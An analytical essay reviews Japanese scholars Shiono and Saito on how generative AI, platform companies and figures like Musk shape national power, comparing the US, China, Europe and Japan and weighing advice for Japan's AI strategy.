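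Shiono gives two explanations for the change. One is personality, since Trump likes to deal directly with strong individuals and founders shape their companies. The other is competition in generative AI, for which companies need advanced chips and light regulation, and so need Washington. The second explanation is more convincing because the executives have very different personalities, but they were all competing in generative AI and all moved towards Trump at about the same time.

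The article describes the American government and platform companies as allies that remain rivals. Trump repealed Biden's AI rules and promoted exports of American AI, but his tariffs raise costs for Apple and Amazon. He also ordered that the AI models the government uses avoid liberal bias, which Shiono compares to Trump's earlier fights with social media. Shiono worries that this could make American models less attractive to democracies that like them for reflecting liberal values. Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, helps explain this mix of support and conflict. The American government faces a few dominant firms at home and rival states abroad, and it relies on digital technology to compete with those states. It can therefore have good reasons to restrain a company and support it at the same time.

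Later events fit this mixed picture better than a simple reconciliation. EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, described how Trump threatened tariffs against governments that regulate American platforms, but warned that his aggressive policies could hurt the companies in the long run. Shiono wrote that Zuckerberg had visited Trump, reportedly to seek his help in the Meta monopoly case. The government went ahead with the trial anyway, and a judge ruled in Meta's favour in November 2025. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, a divided appeals court ruled in September 2026 that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude the AI models of Anthropic, an American company, from its supply chain.

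### Saito on private individuals

Kousuke Saito, a professor at Sophia University in Tokyo, looks at individuals more than companies. His article *The Power of Private Individuals*, published on 9 April 2025 according to the International House of Japan's *Emerging Technologies* page, asks whether a person holds public office and whether they use formal procedures. A president who signs an order is a public figure acting formally. Elon Musk's donations to Republican candidates in 2024 were private but also formal, because election law allows and regulates them. Saito is concerned about private people who have informal influence over matters that governments normally decide.

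His main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, which Ukraine's army has used since 2022. Saito argues that Musk's personal decisions can affect whether the service is available, even though the American government has contracts for it. In 2023 there were reports that Musk had restricted its use in certain Ukrainian operations. Because the Biden administration supported Ukraine, an unelected American could weaken American policy. Saito accepts that any liberal society should allow Musk to disagree with his government, but objects that Musk, unlike most people who disagree, can change the course of a war.

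Shiono describes a bargain in which each side wants something from the other. Saito's Starlink example involves no bargain, since Musk could act without asking. The two accounts lead to different remedies. Courts and Congress can restrain a president and companies that bargain with each other, but a government that relies on a vital service controlled by one person needs firmer contracts or a second supplier. Musk's appointment as a presidential adviser in 2025 combined the two problems, because he held public responsibilities while still running his companies. Saito expected the executive branch to have little incentive to limit Musk's influence as long as he and Trump stayed on good terms.

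They fell out two months later. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station, but he withdrew that threat within hours. Trump did not carry out his threat either.

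## AI as national power, US–China rivalry and Japan's position

Shiono's 2020 book may discuss AI and Japan, but the available records do not show what he wrote about either, and neither appears in the chapter titles or summary in the National Diet Library's record. The book's main link to his later work on AI is an author note in a 2025 report by Shiono and four colleagues. The note lists the book beside two of his articles on generative AI. Those articles and the report, the earliest of which dates from 2023, are the best evidence for how he thinks AI affects national power.

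### Shiono's 2023 article

*Will generative AI hold power in international relations?* came out within about a year of ChatGPT, which had gained 100 million users in two months. Shiono began by saying it was unclear whether science and technology are the same as power, but he thought it natural to assume that states compete to turn them into power. His example was Made in China 2025, the industrial policy that Xi Jinping launched in 2015 for ten sectors, including robotics and aerospace.

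Shiono then described how generative AI could be repurposed. Developers shape a model's answers by choosing its training data and having people rate its responses. Companies use this process to keep out unethical content, but Shiono pointed out that an authoritarian state could use it to build in the regime's ideology. He noted that the Chinese army's newspaper had run a series that April on using ChatGPT to analyse public opinion and confuse people in other countries. He also listed uses outside information warfare, such as controlling drones, directing robots and planning military operations.

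These examples show that generative AI is useful to states, but not that it gives one an advantage over another. If every army can buy the same planning software, none gains much on its rivals. Shiono came closer to an argument about power when he predicted that countries would try to monopolise the technology, and would build their own models or write rules to stop others from interfering in their culture and ideas.

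Shiono concluded that Japan had to develop its own generative AI. He said the government should help secure the chips, while companies and university researchers competed to build the models. "Japan must not drop out of the competition now," he wrote. His worry about foreign ideology is a reason for Japan to have a model it can trust, even if that model is well short of the world's best.

### DeepSeek and the importance of talent

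In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. Shiono discussed it in *A 'Sputnik' moment in the global AI race*, which appeared in Japanese that March and in the *Japan Times* that July. The title refers to the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch alarmed the United States. Shiono attributed the comparison to others and warned against overestimating the model.

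Shiono was most interested in the cost of DeepSeek's AI. The company claimed to have matched OpenAI's leading models while spending less than a tenth as much on training, reportedly $5.6 million, and using a weaker Nvidia chip, the H800. Countries had generally assumed that they needed advanced chips, electricity and world-class researchers to compete in AI. Shiono reasoned that if DeepSeek had managed with less computing power, its people must have made the difference. The company hired for ability over experience and gave young employees a lot of freedom to use its chips. Many had studied at Peking University or Tsinghua University, and very few in the United States or Europe. He concluded that DeepSeek had reinforced the idea that human talent is "the true driver of AI competitiveness", and that countries short of computing power, like Japan, could hope to catch up.

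The cost figure is weaker evidence than it looks. According to DeepSeek's technical report, it covers only the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, and excludes earlier research and experiments. Pajot (2025), in *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, also doubted the company's figures and considered its work a significant optimisation of existing technology rather than a revolution. But he thought DeepSeek gave reason to question a business model based only on buying more computing power.

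Other analysts rejected the Sputnik comparison. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, denied that the release was a turning point. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, called it a new chapter and noted that three other Chinese laboratories had announced strong models at about the same time. Those announcements support part of Shiono's argument, because they suggest that China had many capable researchers and not just one exceptional team. They do not show that talent can replace chips, since DeepSeek's young engineers had thousands of them.

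### How a technology becomes power

The October 2025 report, titled *The Geoeconomics of Generative AI Development Race* in English, tries to explain the conversion Shiono asked about two years earlier. Shiono signed the preface and wrote the chapter on Japan. Kota Umeda, a researcher at the institute, wrote the chapters on the United States and Europe. Kousuke Saito, whose work on private individuals was discussed earlier, wrote the chapter on China and the final chapter, which contains the recommendations. Two interns did background research. The introduction and conclusion are unsigned.

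In the preface, Shiono writes that AI becomes national power only through a combination of money, talent, institutions and compute, meaning the chips and data centres AI runs on. The introduction explains that a technology has to be turned into military strength, competitive industry or institutions before it adds to national power. A country therefore needs to obtain good AI and then use it well, and it can fail at any point.

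Umeda notes that the cost of training the best models has risen exponentially, and that some doubt whether even American investors can keep up. The funding gap between countries is already very large. In 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, while Sakana AI, an unusually well-funded Tokyo start-up, raised about 30 billion yen, or roughly $200 million.

A newly qualified Chinese AI engineer with a doctorate earns about a quarter of the Silicon Valley salary, according to figures Saito cites. This low pay makes Chinese AI cheaper to develop, but it could drive researchers abroad, and China already expects to be short of 4 million AI workers by 2030. Saito is also cautious about China's huge output of research papers. A study of another field, nanotechnology, found that part of the rise in citations came from Chinese researchers citing one another.

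Compute is the input that a rival government can most easily cut off. In October 2022 the United States greatly tightened its export controls on advanced chips and supercomputers, mainly with China in mind, and a year later it added further limits on AI chips. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC then made an advanced chip in China, but they reportedly needed American machines to do it, and production may stall if China cannot replace them. Data centres also need cheap, reliable electricity. Only about ten countries meet all the conditions for building a leading model themselves, according to the introduction.

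Institutions include laws, government agencies and technical standards. They can fail by changing too often, as when Donald Trump, on his first day back in office, cancelled Joe Biden's main AI safety order. They can also hinder AI development, as in February 2023, when the Chinese chatbot ChatYuan went offline three days after its release because it had broken rules.

A country that has all four may still not know how to use them. From August 2023 to December 2024, a Pentagon task force identified 15 uses for generative AI. Its successor planned to spend $100 million over two budget years on trials and related work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Umeda expects the armed services to take time to adopt the technology, and concludes that the United States has no systematic way to turn its lead in AI into national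 power. This is the report's most useful finding, because it means we cannot measure how powerful AI has made a country by counting its researchers or chips.

Saito adds ideas and values to the list. Models learn from human language and reflect the values in it, so a country that exports a model may export its values too. But a model designed to satisfy Chinese censors may appeal less to foreigners. This part of the argument is plausible, but it includes little evidence that people who use a foreign model come to share its values.

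### The four competitors

The report compares countries by how they organise AI development as well as by how much they have.

| | Who leads | Figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Large technology companies | Employed 57% of the world's top 2% of AI researchers in 2022; Nvidia held an estimated 70–95% of the market for AI training chips in 2024 | Policy changes with each president |
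| China | The state, with many competing companies | Employed 12% of those researchers; more than 4,400 AI companies | Too few advanced chips; strict control of content |
| Europe | EU regulators | $1.9 billion in venture capital for generative AI start-ups in the first half of 2024; €4 billion in planned support for 2024–27 | Rules without a strong industry behind them |
| Japan | Large companies, with government help | The government's AI budget request rose 44% to 164 billion yen for 2024 | Short of money, compute and researchers |

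Some of the investment figures are unreliable. Saito's chapter puts Chinese investment in generative AI at $13 billion in 2027 and calls this 33% of AI investment worldwide. That would make the world total about $39 billion, but the next sentence puts China's total AI investment that year at $512 billion. The comparison doesn't depend on these figures, but they aren't a sound basis for judging how fast China is catching up.

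Europe is a test of whether rules alone can give a country power. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and fines for the worst violations can reach 7% of a company's worldwide sales. Umeda interprets the law partly as an attempt to limit American companies while European ones grow. He also reports that EU officials were considering delays in 2025, after large companies lobbied them and Washington moved towards deregulation. Saito thinks it is too early to tell whether a country's rules have much effect abroad when it lacks the technology to back them up.

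### Advice for Japan

In his own chapter, Shiono writes that a state should ideally develop and control its own AI, which he calls "sovereign AI". He shows that Japan is far from doing so. NTT's model tsuzumi has versions with 7 billion and 600 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while OpenAI's much older GPT-3 has 175 billion. NTT kept tsuzumi small partly to save chips and electricity. Other Japanese companies adapt foreign models, as Fujitsu did with one from the Canadian company Cohere and ELYZA did with Meta's Llama.

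The government's main programme for such companies, GENIAC, began in February 2024 and subsidises the compute they need. It has obtained much of that compute from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so Japan is relying partly on American cloud providers in its effort to become less dependent on American AI. A much larger plan would provide at least 10 trillion yen in public support for AI and chips by fiscal 2030. Shiono connects it with Rapidus, a Japanese company that aims to mass-produce the most advanced chips in 2027, and notes that not all of the chip money is for AI.

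Shiono recommends that Japan work with its allies to obtain compute, keep developing models with Japanese data, and prioritize independent development for national security. He also sees promise in distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Some suspect that DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models. Distillation would be cheap, but Japan would still depend on the leading developers, who can forbid the practice or restrict access to their models.

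Saito's final chapter goes further. He makes five recommendations:

1. Japan should accept that it is a "middle power" in generative AI.
2. It should partly withdraw from the race to build foundation models, the large general models behind most AI products, and concentrate on applications in fields such as medicine and manufacturing.
3. It should still invest enough in foundation models to understand them and train experts.
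4. It should regulate faster, and make a strength of testing whether AI is safe and reliable.
5. It should work most closely with the EU on rules, while cooperating with the United States on technology and with other Asian countries on protecting their languages and cultures.

The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with Shiono's 2023 statement that Japan must not drop out. The third reduces the conflict and uses similar language about not falling out of the race. Shiono's chapter never calls for withdrawal, so readers should be careful about attributing that advice to him, although he leads the group and signed the preface.

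Saito points to Japanese carmakers, which tried to develop their own operating systems, had little success and bought foreign ones, without immediately losing their place in the market. His case also finds support in the observation by CFR, an American foreign policy institute, that the countries with the leading AI models will not necessarily gain the most from AI economically. A hospital that uses a foreign model well can benefit as much as one in the country that built it. The weakness of this strategy is that the supplier or its government might withdraw the model. Saito acknowledges the risk and suggests relying on countries with similar values and monitoring how foreign models affect society. He admits that such monitoring, taken to its conclusion, comes close to the logic of Chinese AI policy, though with very different values behind it.

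### Tests of the account

In his DeepSeek article, Shiono suggested that R1 could become the standard model in many countries if it spread along with cheap Chinese chips. His colleague Saito partly supports this view, writing that the American government and Silicon Valley can no longer ignore China's open-source models, and that their low cost could make them a better tool of influence in developing countries than American models. But Saito also finds that Chinese models have not fully caught up in performance, and Shiono's own chapter puts closed models ahead of open ones in 2025. If a Chinese model did become the standard, the reason would therefore be its price more than its quality.

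Shiono's claim about talent is harder to defend. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Saito also reports that at least 17 Chinese local governments, including Shanghai's, have offered AI start-ups vouchers for computing power, because American controls had made it scarce and large companies had taken most of the supply. If talented researchers could make up for a lack of chips, start-ups would hardly need the vouchers.

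China can also restrict exports. In August 2020, during the dispute over TikTok, it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that require an export licence. If it added AI models, Japanese companies could keep a Chinese model they had already downloaded, but they could not be sure of getting the next one. This possibility strengthens Shiono's argument for keeping some ability to build models in Japan. It also makes Saito's advice riskier, because the leading models come from the United States and China.

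Japan has not clearly chosen between the two men's positions. In May 2025 it passed a law to promote AI research and use. The law has no fines and is much closer to Japan's earlier guidelines than to the EU's AI Act, although Saito describes it as part of a move towards more binding regulation. That September, the government's new AI headquarters set the goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and the Cabinet adopted a first basic plan in December. The goal covers both building models and applying them, so it leaves open where Japan should spend limited money.

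### Power without self-sufficiency

Saito's first test of power is whether a country has built a complete system for developing AI, from chips and electricity to researchers. He describes the American system as largely self-contained, but the historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that no country is close to self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply.

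If Miller is right, a country can gain power by controlling one step that others cannot replace. This would change the report's ranking of Europe and Japan. Umeda mentions ASML as an investor in the French AI company Mistral, but ASML's machines probably give Europe more influence over AI than Mistral's models do. Japanese companies make important chipmaking machines and much of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on chips. In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Saito does not include this industry among Japan's sources of power in AI.

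Such control has limits. Every refusal costs Japanese companies sales and gives China another reason to develop a substitute. It also mainly stops other countries from doing things, and would not give Japan's hospitals or armed forces a model they could trust.
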